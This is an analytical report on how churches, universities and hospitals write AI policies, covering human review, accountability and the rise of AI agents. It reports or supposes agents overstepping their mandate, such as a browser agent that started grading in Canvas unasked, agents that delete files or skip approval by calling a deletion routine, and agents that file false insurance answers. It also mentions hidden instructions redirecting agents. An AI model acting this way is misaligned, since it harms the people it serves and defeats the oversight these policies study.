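In Britain, the AI Christian Partnership published a guide for church leaders in the summer of 2026. Christian Today's *New guidance published to help churches use AI wisely* reports the guide's advice to treat AI "as an intern, not an expert". Evangelical Focus' *Artificial Intelligence is not just another resource* (2026) quotes the guide's writers as saying they do not aim to dictate how churches use AI.

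| Document | Who reviews what | Who is accountable | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missouri Baptist Convention | Anyone using AI reviews and verifies all AI-generated content | The same person, for the final result | Template |
| Church Law & Tax | Staff and volunteers review anything AI generates before publishing or using it | Staff and volunteers, who face discipline for violations | Template |
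| Archdiocese of Seattle | A person approves all AI content before distribution, publication or use in a decision | Local leaders, for seeing that people use approved tools properly | Rule |
| Archdiocese of Los Angeles | The user reviews all output before using or forwarding it | The user for checking output, the person in charge for approving outside tools | Rule |
| Catholic Charities USA | Whoever produces or shares AI content verifies it | The people who make decisions using AI | Advice |
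| AI Christian Partnership | A person checks AI-generated material | People, never machines | Advice, with a statement churches can adapt |

Every policy in the table assumes that someone reviews AI output before it is used. The Seattle and Los Angeles rules state this explicitly, and the Missouri Baptist template implies it with its instruction to treat output as suggestions. When a parish employee had no say in choosing the tool, Seattle's division of responsibility is fairer than Missouri's because it gives local leaders a continuing duty after they approve a tool.

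The British guide's comparison of AI to an intern could also apply to agents, though the guide doesn't seem to use it that way. A sensible supervisor reads an intern's drafts, but also decides whether the intern gets a key to the filing cabinet or may write to members without review. For an agent, this would mean restricting its access to records and its permission to send messages. The advice reported by Christian Today concerns content. It recommends checking what AI produces and using it mainly to critique or refine work. The comparison also fails on blame, because an intern can answer for a mistake, whereas the guide itself argues that AI has no moral agency.

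Some churches review the planned use of AI as well as its output. Under the Latter-day Saint principles, an AI working group reviews all public-facing uses, while employees weigh internal uses for themselves. Reviewing planned uses suits agents better than proofreading does, because reviewers can ask what an agent will be able to access before anyone turns it on. The Diocese of Orange in California has an AI Council of clergy, staff and others that meets quarterly and keeps a guidebook up to date. A council that meets quarterly won't catch a bad email, but it could lead the diocese to withdraw the tool that sent it. In Los Angeles, the technology department may monitor what users enter and what the tools produce, but the handbook doesn't require it to.

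### Where agents and automated actions appear

The Church Law & Tax template names "agentic AI" in its scope and lists calendar and event scheduling among acceptable uses, but its review clause covers only what a tool generates. A separate clause requires special approval for AI-made materials, such as code, that may affect the church's IT systems. A strict reader could extend that clause to an agent that edits the membership database, but its wording suggests that the drafters had software in mind.

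Seattle's policy calls for ethical discernment "especially when AI systems operate autonomously" and requires a person to approve all AI content before distribution. It also recommends Microsoft Copilot for automating routine tasks, including email responses. This recommendation is consistent with the approval rule if Copilot drafts replies and a person sends them, but not if Copilot sends them itself.

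Two dioceses have firmer limits, according to an August 2026 survey of diocesan policies by The Pillar, a Catholic news outlet. The Diocese of Paterson, New Jersey, regulates an action by prohibiting AI systems from posting on diocesan social media accounts without human oversight. In Mississippi, the Diocese of Biloxi's *Decree of Promulgation* (2025) put a policy into force on January 1, 2026 that, as The Pillar describes it, bars AI systems from accessing confidential information, including emails or calendars. Biloxi's rule is the most effective of these against a runaway agent because it withholds access, but it also rules out a harmless scheduling assistant.

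Elsewhere the vocabulary has changed more than the rules. According to Evangelical Focus, the British guide encourages using "Agentic AI" to summarize meetings, plan events, design newsletters and edit texts, most of which an ordinary chatbot can do. In the Catholic Charities guide, "agents" are conversational programs, and the concern is that clients should know they are talking to a machine. Faith & Leadership, an online magazine, advises religious leaders to distinguish agents from earlier tools, but this advice is not a policy.

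The two templates and the Seattle and Los Angeles policies contain no general rule on which actions an agent may take without approval. Other churches may have one. The Pillar found that few dioceses publish their AI policies, and some told it they were still writing theirs.

### An agent that sends pastoral follow-up messages

Suppose a church adopts the Missouri Baptist template unchanged. Its administrator connects an agent to the membership database and the church's email account, and tells it to email anyone who has missed three Sundays or asked for prayer every Monday. One week the agent emails a woman who had asked for prayer about her marriage. The message is warm and accurate, but it goes to the address on file, which she shares with her husband.

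The template clearly applies to the agent. Clause 2 covers anyone doing church work with AI tools, and clause 3 defines AI as software that generates or analyzes content, including AI features inside other software. The agent reads records and writes messages, so it meets that definition. But the definition doesn't mention sending a message or changing a record, and no later clause covers either.

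Clause 5 offers the most protection. It forbids entering members' contact information, or prayer requests containing personal details, into AI tools. On a natural reading, an administrator who followed it would never have connected the database. The weak point is the word "enter", which suggests a person pasting text into a chat window. Here the administrator clicked a button to connect two systems, and the agent fetched the records itself. If the database vendor had switched on an AI feature, nobody at the church would have entered anything. The clause also bans entering passwords, but many services let a user connect an agent without giving it one.

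Under clause 4, the administrator must review and verify all AI-generated content and take responsibility for the final result. Letting the messages go out unread breaks this rule, but reading them might not have helped, because the text was accurate and went to the wrong recipient. Clause 4 calls for accuracy and theological faithfulness but doesn't mention recipients. Under the same clause, users are supposed to treat AI output as suggestions, which is impossible once the husband has opened the email.

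Clause 9 has the church name a person or group to approve new tools. If the church approved its database years ago, an agent that arrives in a software update may not look like a new tool. The clause does not require the approver to check what a tool can access or whether it can send messages. In the template's sample public statement, the church assures members that real people create and oversee ministry communications, which would no longer be true if the agent wrote and sent messages on its own.

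So the template gives the church grounds to reprimand the administrator, and clause 4 makes the administrator responsible even if the pastor requested the messages and the designated approver agreed to the agent. Any legal claim by the woman would more likely be against the church. Clause 4 would work much as intended if the agent could only save drafts and the administrator checked the addresses too, but the template doesn't call for a drafts-only setting.

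Other churches' rules would stop the agent at different points. Biloxi's would prevent the connection to the email account, and Seattle's would require a person to approve each message. The Church Law & Tax template allows sensitive data in a tool if its provider gives suitable written assurances, so review before use might be the only rule left to stop the agent. The Latter-day Saint General Handbook, updated in December 2025, tells members not to enter personal member data into AI tools that the Church doesn't provide or manage, but this wouldn't rule out an agent that the Church itself supplied.

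The Brentwood Statement holds that AI should never replace counseling, personal discipleship or mentoring, and that people are to minister to other people. The Diocese of Orange likewise bars AI from replacing human interaction in pastoral care. Better engineering wouldn't answer this objection, because on this view even a perfectly addressed message could be wrong if the woman took it as a sign that her pastor had thought of her.

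### How many churches have a written policy

Recent surveys suggest that few churches have a written AI policy, but their estimates differ. Pushpay, which sells giving and management software to churches, produced a 2026 report with the research firm Barna Group, based on responses from more than 1,300 church leaders. It found that 33% of churches used AI in ministry or operations and 5% had any AI policy.

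Exponential's *Your Church Needs an AI Policy, and Here’s How To Start* (2026) reports that 9% of surveyed churches had a formal AI policy. Exponential, a church-planting organization, ran the survey with the website ChurchTechToday, and its article gives no sample size. The two had surveyed 594 church leaders a year earlier, according to ChurchTechToday. Exponential's *AI in Churches 2025* (2025) reported that 73% had no AI policy, so up to 27% had some kind of policy.

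Churches are unlikely to have abandoned two-thirds of their AI policies in a year. Part of the drop probably comes from the word "formal", since a leader might count a page of staff guidelines as a policy in one survey and not in the next. The mix of respondents may have changed too. Exponential writes that the other 91% of churches use AI every week without written guidelines, but a church with no formal policy may still have guidelines, and only 78% of the leaders in the survey used AI weekly or daily.

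The survey's respondents may also be unrepresentative. ChurchTechToday notes that its editor-in-chief, Kenny Jahng, also directs Exponential's AI program and founded an online community for pastors exploring AI, which has more than 8,100 members. If many respondents came through those channels, the survey would overstate AI use and perhaps how common policies are. ChurchTechToday describes its 2025 sample as large enough for 95% confidence, but a large sample doesn't correct for bias in who chose to reply. Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a sounder method, in which interviewers telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors from a random sample of churches and analysts weighted the answers by region and church size. Asking such a sample about written policies would give a more reliable figure.

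The results of a poll on church AI policies would depend on what counts as having a policy. Deseret News reports that the General Handbook guides 32,000 Latter-day Saint congregations. Few of them would need to write their own rules. Similarly, a Catholic parish in Biloxi comes under the bishop's decree. A leader in either place could truthfully tell a pollster that the congregation had never written an AI policy.

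## Policy texts and review practice at universities

Like the church rules, university rules on AI were first written for people who paste text into a chatbot. Since late 2025, several universities have added rules or advice about agents, ranging from a ban on certain browsers to detailed plans for tracing an agent's requests across systems.

### A rule written for chatbots

In an addendum to its *Acceptable Use Policy*, the California Institute of the Arts (CalArts) makes users responsible for the content they "generate or disseminate" with AI tools, a typical rule from the chatbot period. Users must check the content's accuracy, deal with any bias and make sure it doesn't infringe intellectual property. The AI tool is "not a shield for accountability", so a student can't blame it for factual errors in an assignment, and an administrator can't blame it for a biased message.

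This clause works well for a chatbot but only partly fits an agent. Suppose a CalArts administrator asks an agent to tidy a shared drive, and the agent makes one folder public and deletes another. Making a folder public arguably counts as disseminating content, but the clause doesn't cover the deletion, which neither generates nor disseminates anything. The addendum also tells users not to "input" confidential information into unapproved tools, and "input" has the same weakness as "enter" in the Missouri Baptist template.

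Universities are replacing such texts unevenly. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026), approved in June, replaced a 2024 guideline on generative AI and added advice on agents. Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) is two months newer but still defines an AI tool as software that produces or transforms content in response to a prompt or input. Its effective date is blank, so it may not be in force yet. By default, the policy prohibits AI use without a professor's written permission, which would still rule out an agent wherever the professor hasn't allowed AI.

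### Bans on agentic browsers

In February 2026, Mid Sweden University banned the agentic browsers ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI), Comet (Perplexity) and Dia (The Browser Company). The university explains that such a browser gains the same access as its user, so a mistake or a malicious website can affect the university's systems (*Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted*, 2026). The ban covers university devices, and also private devices when people use them for work through the university's network or cloud services. It does not cover chat services that have no access to files or internal systems, because users choose what information to give those services.

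Mid Sweden's list of three banned browsers will go out of date quickly, but the university also allows only approved AI tools for work, and that rule covers browsers missing from the list. Another advantage of the ban is that nobody has to work out who was to blame for an agent's mistake, because installing the browser is already a breach and the user has full control over installing it.

The University of Central Florida (UCF) gives advice instead of a rule. It urges students, faculty and staff not to install or use agents on university devices or on any device that connects to university data. Besides the deleted emails, its main worry is passwords, because an agent that answers someone's email or takes a test in the university's course system needs that person's login, which a careless or dishonest vendor could expose. UCF's statement that agentic browsers and desktop apps currently have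 "no safe examples or applications" is too sweeping, since an agent on a separate computer with no university login can do little to university data. But few people will set up a separate computer, and the advice doesn't apply to one.

### Conditions for using an agent

The University of Vermont (UVM) permits agents and applies the attribution rule to them in full. Its *Agentic AI Guidance*, an early release last updated in August 2026, tells people to treat an agent's actions as their own. If the agent moves, shares or deletes something, the user is responsible for making sure the action was appropriate and authorized. A person must review data changes, messages to outsiders, financial or operational actions and system changes before they happen. If effective oversight isn't possible, UVM asks people to consider whether an agent suits the task.

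A companion page, UVM's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, bases the duty to review on the moral status of AI systems. Because they "cannot be held accountable for actions taken", people must review whatever they produce. That is a good reason to require review, but it doesn't make review possible. An agent that updates 300 records overnight has the same moral standing as one that drafts a memo, but only the memo is easy to check beforehand. UVM protects the records by requiring approval before the agent acts.

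Stanford advises people to give an agent a separate service account where feasible, one that belongs to the software rather than to a person. The agent should have read-only access unless it needs to change something, and it should ask for confirmation before external actions such as sending messages, changing permissions, publishing, deleting or buying. People should try a new agent on small batches first, and in a test environment if one is available. A separate account makes Vermont's principle easier to apply fairly, because the employee's actions and the agent's can then be logged separately. This may not be feasible for an agentic browser, which normally works inside its user's own logged-in session.

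The University of Kansas's June 2026 advisory, *AI Agents*, tells people not to let agents control active sessions in clinical, personnel, finance or research systems. It warns that an agent can delete files or change grades "often before you can intervene". Yet it also tells people to watch a running agent closely and stop it if it starts making unintended changes. If the warning is right, watching won't reliably prevent the damage, so keeping agents out of critical systems is more important.

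Two universities have formal policies that cover agents. The President's Cabinet at Millersville University in Pennsylvania approved *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 1, 2025. Under this policy, every agent deployment needs a sponsoring department and a named human supervisor. A scheduling assistant requires only a notice to the IT department, a bot that advises students requires departmental review, and a system that influences grades, admissions or employment requires a formal review by security, data and risk staff. Agents must keep basic activity logs, and someone must be able to stop them immediately.

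Millersville requires a human check before action only for significant academic, financial or employment decisions. An agent could email the wrong students about a canceled class without needing approval at the time, so the safeguard is the earlier review of the agent's purpose and access. That is a sensible trade-off for routine messages. The sponsoring department remains accountable for the agent's safe operation, so responsibility doesn't rest entirely on whoever was using it that day.

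United States University has stricter rules in its catalog. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an agent that can change records, send messages, submit forms or make transactions needs explicit approval "for each action scope", so approval to read a calendar doesn't cover sending invitations. The policy also requires human confirmation for consequential actions, audit logs, a kill switch, and limits on the rate and number of transactions.

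Any of these approvals can become outdated when a vendor changes its product. Under the University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance, security staff review a vendor's system again whenever the product changes, including when it gets a new model version, and whenever the intended use changes significantly. This covers agents added through a software update, which the church templates did not cover. It also creates a lot of work, because vendors update their models often.

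### Wharton's guidelines

Wharton covers the mechanics in more detail than the other universities do, but much of its text is a proposal. It starts by assuming that university policy doesn't prohibit agents and that users are accountable for anything an agent does on their behalf. Wharton bases the second assumption partly on electronic-agent law, which supports it less than Wharton supposes.

The central proposal concerns PennKey, the login for systems across the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). Once someone has logged in, an agentic browser can use the open session to act as that person. Wharton suggests that Penn let agents reach its systems only through "mechanisms explicitly intended and documented to support that access", and that it expressly prohibit them from using a PennKey session. Anyone who broke the rule would at least lose access to the affected systems until the university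 settled on a remedy.

Wharton offers this wording in two versions. One puts the ban in the policy itself, and the other refers to separate guidelines that staff can update more easily. Both are suggestions for the University of Pennsylvania to consider, since a PennKey rule has to bind everyone who has a PennKey. An older version of Penn's general AI guidance covers only generative AI and includes a request that readers not treat it as a final policy.

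Agents would use a dedicated interface instead of an open session. It would be built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a system to offer an agent particular data or functions. The user logs in and delegates some of their access for a limited time, and the system records that the request came from an agent. Wharton distinguishes agents that augment their user from agents that imitate them, and the interface is meant to keep the two separate.

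A table in the guidelines matches the sensitivity of data to the type of agent account:

| Agent account | Low | Moderate | Moderate, with personal or student records | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary commercial account | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Account under Penn's protections | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protected account that keeps no data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

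The ban on personal and student records in the middle row is provisional. It depends on whether Penn must be able to erase a person's data on request, which it couldn't do if an agent's chat history kept a copy.

The table governs what data an agent may see, but an agent can also do harm with data that isn't sensitive. For example, it could send a thousand people a wrong date taken from a public web page. Wharton therefore also requires an agent to show the user its planned action and get the user's acceptance first.

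Wharton wants linked logs from the agent service, the MCP interface and the system that holds the data, so that staff can trace what agents did. In its example, an agent in Penn's managed version of ChatGPT requests data from Canvas, the software that holds course materials and assignments. A valid request appears in all three logs. If a request appears in the interface and Canvas logs but not in the agent service's log, someone has connected an agent that Penn didn't approve. Staff can also compare what the user authorized with what the agent fetched, which may reveal that a hidden instruction redirected the agent.

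These comparisons require people with access to all the logs and time to act on them, and Wharton acknowledges that staffing may limit how many systems Penn can connect. Even with enough staff, the logs may not distinguish an agent's request from a student's, because an agent working through the student's browser can leave the same entry in Canvas as the student would. The linked logs therefore work best on agents that use the official route.

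In some products, the language model determines which actions need the user's consent. Wharton calls this insufficient oversight unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk for the data and systems involved. An agent that misreads "archive these files" as an instruction to delete them can also misclassify the deletion as routine and proceed without requesting approval. A policy that requires a human in the loop should therefore also specify what triggers an approval request, preferably through a fixed rule in the software. Wharton adds that managers must give staff room to check properly and that training should address approval fatigue.

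### Accountability without enough information

Wharton holds users accountable for choices it believes they can't make well. It proposes training that would tell users about "the liability they personally adopt" when they use AI tools with university systems, and also that they won't have enough information to judge whether a product or connection is suitable for anything beyond the least sensitive data. Wharton doubts that a typical user could work out the right controls even with training, and notes that an uninformed user can make a series of reasonable decisions and still expose university data. Even a PennKey login doesn't mean that Penn has authorized the access.

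On this account, many users would not meet the knowledge condition for blame, and employment law often limits personal liability.

Wharton believes that agents are probably already using its systems and that it has no reliable way to detect them. In practice, a rule that holds every user accountable would then affect only those who report their own mistakes and the few whom staff happen to catch. Employees would therefore have a reason not to report their mistakes.

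Wharton responds by giving users a "virtuous path", a set of approved agents and connections with clear instructions, and blocking other routes where it can. This largely removes the unfairness, because users then answer for whether they kept to the approved path, which they can know. But the guidelines don't cover cases where a user stays on the path and the agent still does damage. Agents and the systems they connect to must both pass a risk review, which suggests that the people who approved a connection should answer for its design, but the opening assumption still makes the user responsible for "any actions".

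Some of the proposed controls don't depend on detecting agents. Penn's personnel system already requires people to log in again, so an agent can't continue from an open session without its user's help. Penn could also restrict sensitive systems to computers that it manages. Neither control is much use for Canvas, because students need it every day on their own devices. Wharton accepts that the university will probably have to tolerate agents that imitate users on such systems, and recommends warning students that there will be consequences if the university identifies one.

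| Institution | Date | Status | Who answers | What needs prior approval | What is logged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CalArts | Undated | Rule | The user, for content | Tools that handle confidential data | Not specified |
| Mid Sweden University | February 2026 | Rule | The user, for removing a banned browser | AI tools for work; any return to a banned browser | Not specified |
| UCF | Undated | Guidance | Not specified | Not specified; advises against agents | Not specified |
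| UVM | August 2026 | Guidance, early release | The user, for the agent's actions | Data and system changes, outside messages, financial and operational actions | Agent activity |
| Stanford | Undated | Guidance | Not specified | External actions | No set list; users find out what the agent records |
| University of Kansas | June 2026 | Guidance | Not specified | Automation of official work | Not specified |
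| Millersville University | December 2025 | Rule | Individuals; the sponsoring department for its agents | Riskier deployments; significant decisions | Basic agent activity |
| United States University | Undated | Rule | A named person with authority over the result | Each type of action; consequential actions | Audit logs of agents |
| Wharton | Undated | Proposal | The user | Agent accounts and connections; the agent's actions | Requests, at each system they pass through |

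### Agents that submit coursework

Early in 2026 the entrepreneur Advait Paliwal launched Einstein, an agent designed to connect to Canvas. An Inside Higher Ed report on the launch, reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), explains that such agents can complete entire online courses. The blog NeuroDojo (2026) quotes the sales page of a coursework agent without naming the agent. The student links a Canvas account once, and the agent then logs in with the student's credentials, views the assignments and submits the work. The page's answer to whether a professor will know is that the agent submits from the student's account "just like you would".

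General-purpose agents can do much the same. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's agent logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. It also mentions a report that Comet entered Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. Harnish's *AI Agents, Browsers, and Assessment*, a faculty handout prepared with Google's Gemini, points out that cheating with a chatbot took some effort, because the student had to copy the question, paste in the answer, format it and submit it. With an agent, one instruction can cover everything due that day.

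The attribution rule still holds here, since a student who sends an agent to take a quiz can hardly blame the agent. But rules that make students responsible for their work often treat error as the main danger. In coursework, a perfect answer that the student didn't produce can be just as bad, because the grade is supposed to show what the student can do. One sample syllabus statement in the University of Pennsylvania's *Creating AI Policies* allows generative AI "for any purpose in this class" if students cite it, and makes them responsible for accuracy and quality. Read literally, the statement would allow an agent to write an accurate essay, cite itself and submit the work without the student ever opening it. An instructor who adopted that wording probably expected the student at least to read the draft, an assumption that protected some of the learning and that nobody had needed to write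 down.

Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania kept the tool framing but still needed a separate ban on agents. Its *Academic Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes generative AI as "a tool, not an author" and makes students accountable for the AI's errors, but it also prohibits them from using agents to complete coursework unless the policy makes an exception. It notes that some outside organizations where students train may allow or even require agents. The policy covers teaching and research but not administrative staff, so an agent in the registrar's office would need another rule.

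*Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a California Virtual Campus white paper for the state's community colleges, recommends that honesty policies and syllabuses name both agents and "digital impersonation". "Impersonation" is a slightly awkward word for an agent that uses a student's account with the student's permission. United States University's requirement that students remain "the author and decision maker" describes the misconduct more precisely.

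At Harvard Extension School, AI rules depend on the course. The school teaches mostly online and lets instructors replace its baseline rules with their own, which range from complete bans to structured use, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Extension School Instructors Navigate AI in the Classroom Amid Decentralized Policies* (2026). This lets the rules fit the subject, but each instructor who writes their own has to remember to mention agents.

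### Changes to course software and assessment

California's white paper recommends that colleges stop issuing students API tokens, which let outside software into Canvas, except when absolutely necessary. The state system is also testing multifactor login and network blocks. These measures protect well against a stranger with a stolen password but less well against a student who wants to give an agent access, because the student can approve the login request and an agentic browser doesn't need a token. Missouri's guidelines tell people not to open Canvas with an unapproved agentic browser and warn that an agent could collect restricted information there, such as the class roster.

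Course software companies can't reliably enforce such a rule. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) explains that no provider, including Blackboard, can reliably detect agents, because they use the student's account and look almost exactly like the student. Blackboard wants AI developers to attach a cryptographic signature to every request an agent makes, so that universities could detect the agent and apply their own policies. This would work only for agents whose makers cooperate. *Six Words and a Login*, an AI-assisted blog post by rawveg, summarizes New York Times reporting from August 2026 that AI companies had declined to make agents identify themselves on course platforms, and that Perplexity objected, citing student privacy and security.

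The Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents scholars of language and literature, had already asked for more control. MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025) discusses an October 2025 statement by the MLA's council, which Downes quotes as demanding that institutions have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed". The pressure on software companies has had mixed results. After the outrage over Einstein, Canvas's owner, Instructure, announced its own agent to take over time-consuming tasks, according to MLA's *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026). Universities may therefore have to decide which agents to allow inside Canvas as well as which to keep out.

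Universities can avoid having to detect AI use by changing the assessment. Missouri suggests paper quizzes, work done in class and short recordings in which students explain how they reached an answer. Kansas recommends a lockdown browser, which limits what else a student can open during an online exam. *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes a larger change to a Carnegie Mellon software course that usually has 100 to 170 students. Agents could do all of its assignments, so Kästner stopped using homework to test understanding and now relies on exams, conversations with teaching assistants and video demonstrations. The learning goals have barely changed. Kästner admits that some of the new methods go against the evidence on good teaching.

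Such changes also have drawbacks for students. California's white paper warns that returning to in-person proctoring or handwritten exams would disproportionately affect working adults, students with disabilities and people who depend on online courses. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* takes a softer approach to practice work, advising instructors to tell students openly that nobody can monitor every use of AI and to ask them what they would lose by automating a task. That may persuade a student who wants to pass the final exam, but probably not one whose course is entirely online and has no supervised exam.

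### Evidence of enforcement

Several of these rules include written penalties. Mid Sweden contacts anyone who uses a banned browser and requires them to uninstall it immediately. Robert Morris can sanction students under its academic integrity policy and employees under its disciplinary procedures. United States University can withdraw access or take academic or employment action. The guidance from Vermont, Stanford, Kansas and Central Florida sets no penalties of its own.

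None of these texts reports a case in which a university penalized someone for an agent's actions, states how many banned browsers were found, or provides evidence that supervisors read the logs. Millersville lets departments cover general trends in their annual updates instead of auditing individual projects, so even its internal reports do not have to show whether a supervisor checked anything.

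Better figures on students may come from universities such as San José State, where the revised *Academic Integrity Policy* bars instructors from imposing an academic sanction without reporting it to the university. However, the reports will cover every kind of misconduct, so they will be useful here only if someone records whether an agent was involved.

Agent use is also hard to prove. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes a retreat from software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Robert Morris, Yeshiva and United States University all reject a detector's result as sufficient evidence by itself. Even a perfect detector of AI writing couldn't show whether the student or an agent submitted the work. Yeshiva lets instructors ask for drafts, chat transcripts, version histories and a follow-up conversation. However, an agent that types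 into a document can leave a version history too. If a student can't explain an essay in the conversation, the instructor has good reason to doubt that the student wrote it, but still won't know whether an agent, a chatbot or a friend did.

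## Policy texts and review practice at hospitals

Hospitals had rules about who may do what long before they had AI. A nurse can take a patient's blood pressure without asking anyone, but only a licensed prescriber can sign a prescription. Hospital AI policies likewise require more oversight for riskier uses, whereas most of the church policies require the same check on everything. The hospital policies are less clear about what should happen when the AI carries out the act itself.

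### Nebraska's policy and an agent that moves appointments

Nebraska Medicine, a health system, shares an AI policy with the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). UNMC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026), in force since June 2026, makes a "qualified human" responsible for interpreting AI output and making final decisions. It calls this person a "learner intermediary", probably a slip for "learned intermediary", a term in American product-liability law for the doctor who stands between a drug's maker and the patient. Four clauses fill in the principle:

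- Clause 6.2.1: AI may not be the final decision-maker in place of clinicians, operational leaders and other professionals.
- Clause 6.2.2: Staff must review AI output before acting on it.
- Clause 6.2.3: Patients may request human review of decisions that AI influenced.
- Clause 6.2.4: Oversight must suit the level of risk. The institution may adjust it according to a system's risk class, performance and validation, but a qualified human remains accountable either way.

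Suppose a heart clinic gives an AI agent access to its appointment system. A cardiologist calls in sick, and the agent moves 18 patients to new dates and texts them. One of them started a blood thinner last week and now has to wait five weeks for a check that was due in one week. No employee saw the new dates before the texts went out.

Clause 6.2.2 is written for cases in which an employee acts on something the AI produced. Here the agent itself acted, so no employee broke the clause. The user duties, listed separately, are more relevant because they include not relying on AI output as the sole basis for a clinical or operational decision. But the agent's list became the new schedule without any employee deciding to rely on it.

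Clause 6.2.1 is more useful. Deciding which patient can wait five weeks is a clinical judgment, and the agent made the final decision. The clinic's manager could reply that the real decision was to let the agent fill the earliest free slots, and that the agent only carried it out. That reply is reasonable when a routine check-up moves by two days, but not for the patient on the blood thinner, whose case nobody considered.

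The patient's right to human review helps here, because a clerk can usually find an earlier slot. But the patient can use that right only if they know that AI made the change. Another clause requires staff to disclose AI that communicates directly with patients about their care, and a text with a new appointment time probably counts.

Clause 6.2.4 arguably allows the clinic to let the agent work alone. If the hospital classed rescheduling as low risk and the agent had performed well in tests, checking its changes weekly might be appropriate oversight. The policy doesn't make clear whether this flexibility overrides the duty to review output first. If it doesn't, the agent can only propose changes.

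Either way a person remains accountable, but this attribution rule becomes harder to defend as the hospital relaxes its oversight. The accountable person sees less and can prevent less, yet the policy doesn't reduce their accountability to match. It also doesn't specify who that person is. The hospital's inventory of AI systems must promote clear ownership, including an IT owner and an operational owner for each system. Holding the operational owner accountable for the heart clinic's agent would be fairer than blaming the clerk on duty that morning. The policy makes this harder by putting the employee who installs a system and the employee who uses it in a single category, "Deployer/User".

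### The same clauses and insurance requests

Suppose an agent files requests for prior authorization, the approval that many American insurers require before paying for a treatment. It reads a patient's chart, fills in the insurer's form for a back scan and submits it. The agent answers the form's question about earlier treatment with six weeks of physical therapy, but the chart contains only a referral, and the patient never went.

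The rule about final decisions has little effect here, because the insurer makes the final decision on coverage. The duty to review output has the same gap as before. The patient's right to request a review is also nearly useless, because patients seldom see these forms, whereas the patient whose appointment was moved would notice the new date. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) note in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that patients and families have traditionally detected harm early, but that much clinical AI is invisible to them.

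The remaining clause, which is risk-based, gives good reason to treat the two agents differently. If the scheduling agent moves an appointment by mistake, the clinic can move it back. But a false statement to an insurer stays in the insurer's records even after the hospital corrects it, and if the insurer has already paid, the hospital may have to return the money and explain the error. The insurance agent should therefore wait for a person's approval before each submission, while the scheduling agent could move routine visits without approval and refer the rest to a nurse.

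Nebraska's definitions suit agents better than those of the Missouri Baptist template or CalArts, which cover content. Nebraska's policy counts some forms of automation as AI when they perform "autonomous actions affecting institutional operations, data, or individuals", so both agents would clearly fall within its scope.

Under Nebraska's policy, if a vendor adds AI to approved software such as the health record system, a material change in the software's autonomy may also require a new review. This would cover an update that let a feature send insurance requests instead of only drafting them. The University of Minnesota's rule is stricter, because staff there must review every product change. Nebraska's has the advantage of singling out autonomy, so reviewers can give cosmetic changes less attention than changes in what the software can do on its own.

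### The Kansas template

The Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonpartisan research organization, offers hospitals a policy they can complete by checking boxes, *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026). Neither the template nor its companion document, *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), has a rule that names AI agents, but several of their general rules would still apply to agents.

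The template defines a human in the loop as a qualified person who approves AI output before it influences "a patient care decision or official action". This wording avoids the gap in Nebraska's clause because it applies whether a person or an agent carries out the action. Sending a form to an insurer is plausibly an official action, so the qualified person would have to approve it first. Clinicians must also validate AI-assisted findings before these affect a patient's care, and the attending physician must approve autonomous treatment orders.

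Everything else depends on three risk tiers. Tier A covers patient care, clinical decisions and identifiable patient data, and requires a licensed clinician to review all outputs. Insurance requests belong in this tier. Tier B covers operations such as staff scheduling, and Tier C covers internal tasks such as checking grammar.

The heart clinic's agent is harder to assign to a tier. KHI lists patient scheduling under Tier B in the companion guide, but the template bars identifiable patient data from Tier B, and nobody can reschedule patients without knowing who they are. If the template takes precedence, the agent moves up to Tier A and a licensed clinician has to check all 18 appointments. That check would have protected the patient on the blood thinner. It would also take a nurse's time for every moved check-up, so a busy clinic might be tempted to leave the agent in Tier B.

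The tiers classify AI tools mainly by the data they handle and how close they come to patient care. A tool's ability to act without asking matters only under the reclassification rule, which requires a tool whose use expands to "increased automation" to move to the higher tier immediately. That is stricter than Nebraska's "may require", but it changes nothing for a tool already in Tier A.

KHI requires a qualified coder or clinician to approve AI-suggested billing codes before the hospital submits them to Medicare or Medicaid, however confident the tool is. Wharton worried about products that leave the timing of consent requests to the model. This rule avoids that problem because every submission triggers the check. The rule exists partly because a hospital that overbills the federal government can owe civil penalties and three times the damages under the False Claims Act.

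The template is also more specific about emergencies. KHI tells hospitals to name a role, not just a department, that staff should contact about an AI error, such as the charge nurse and then the chief medical officer. The chief medical officer can suspend a tool immediately over patient safety, and the IT director can do so over security. In Nebraska, an oversight committee reviews serious concerns and may suspend a system, but other bodies carry out its final decisions, and a committee is poorly suited to stopping an agent that is texting patients overnight.

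Staff may use only tools in the hospital's register, which lists each tool's purpose, tier, oversight owner and review dates. The register has no column for which systems a tool can change or whether it acts without approval. Such a column would be easy to add and would let an auditor quickly see which entries are agents.

All of this is a template, and most of its protections are boxes that a hospital can leave blank.

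### Accreditors' guidance and who pays for it

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It covers scheduling and prior authorization as well as clinical tools, but sets no separate rule for agents.

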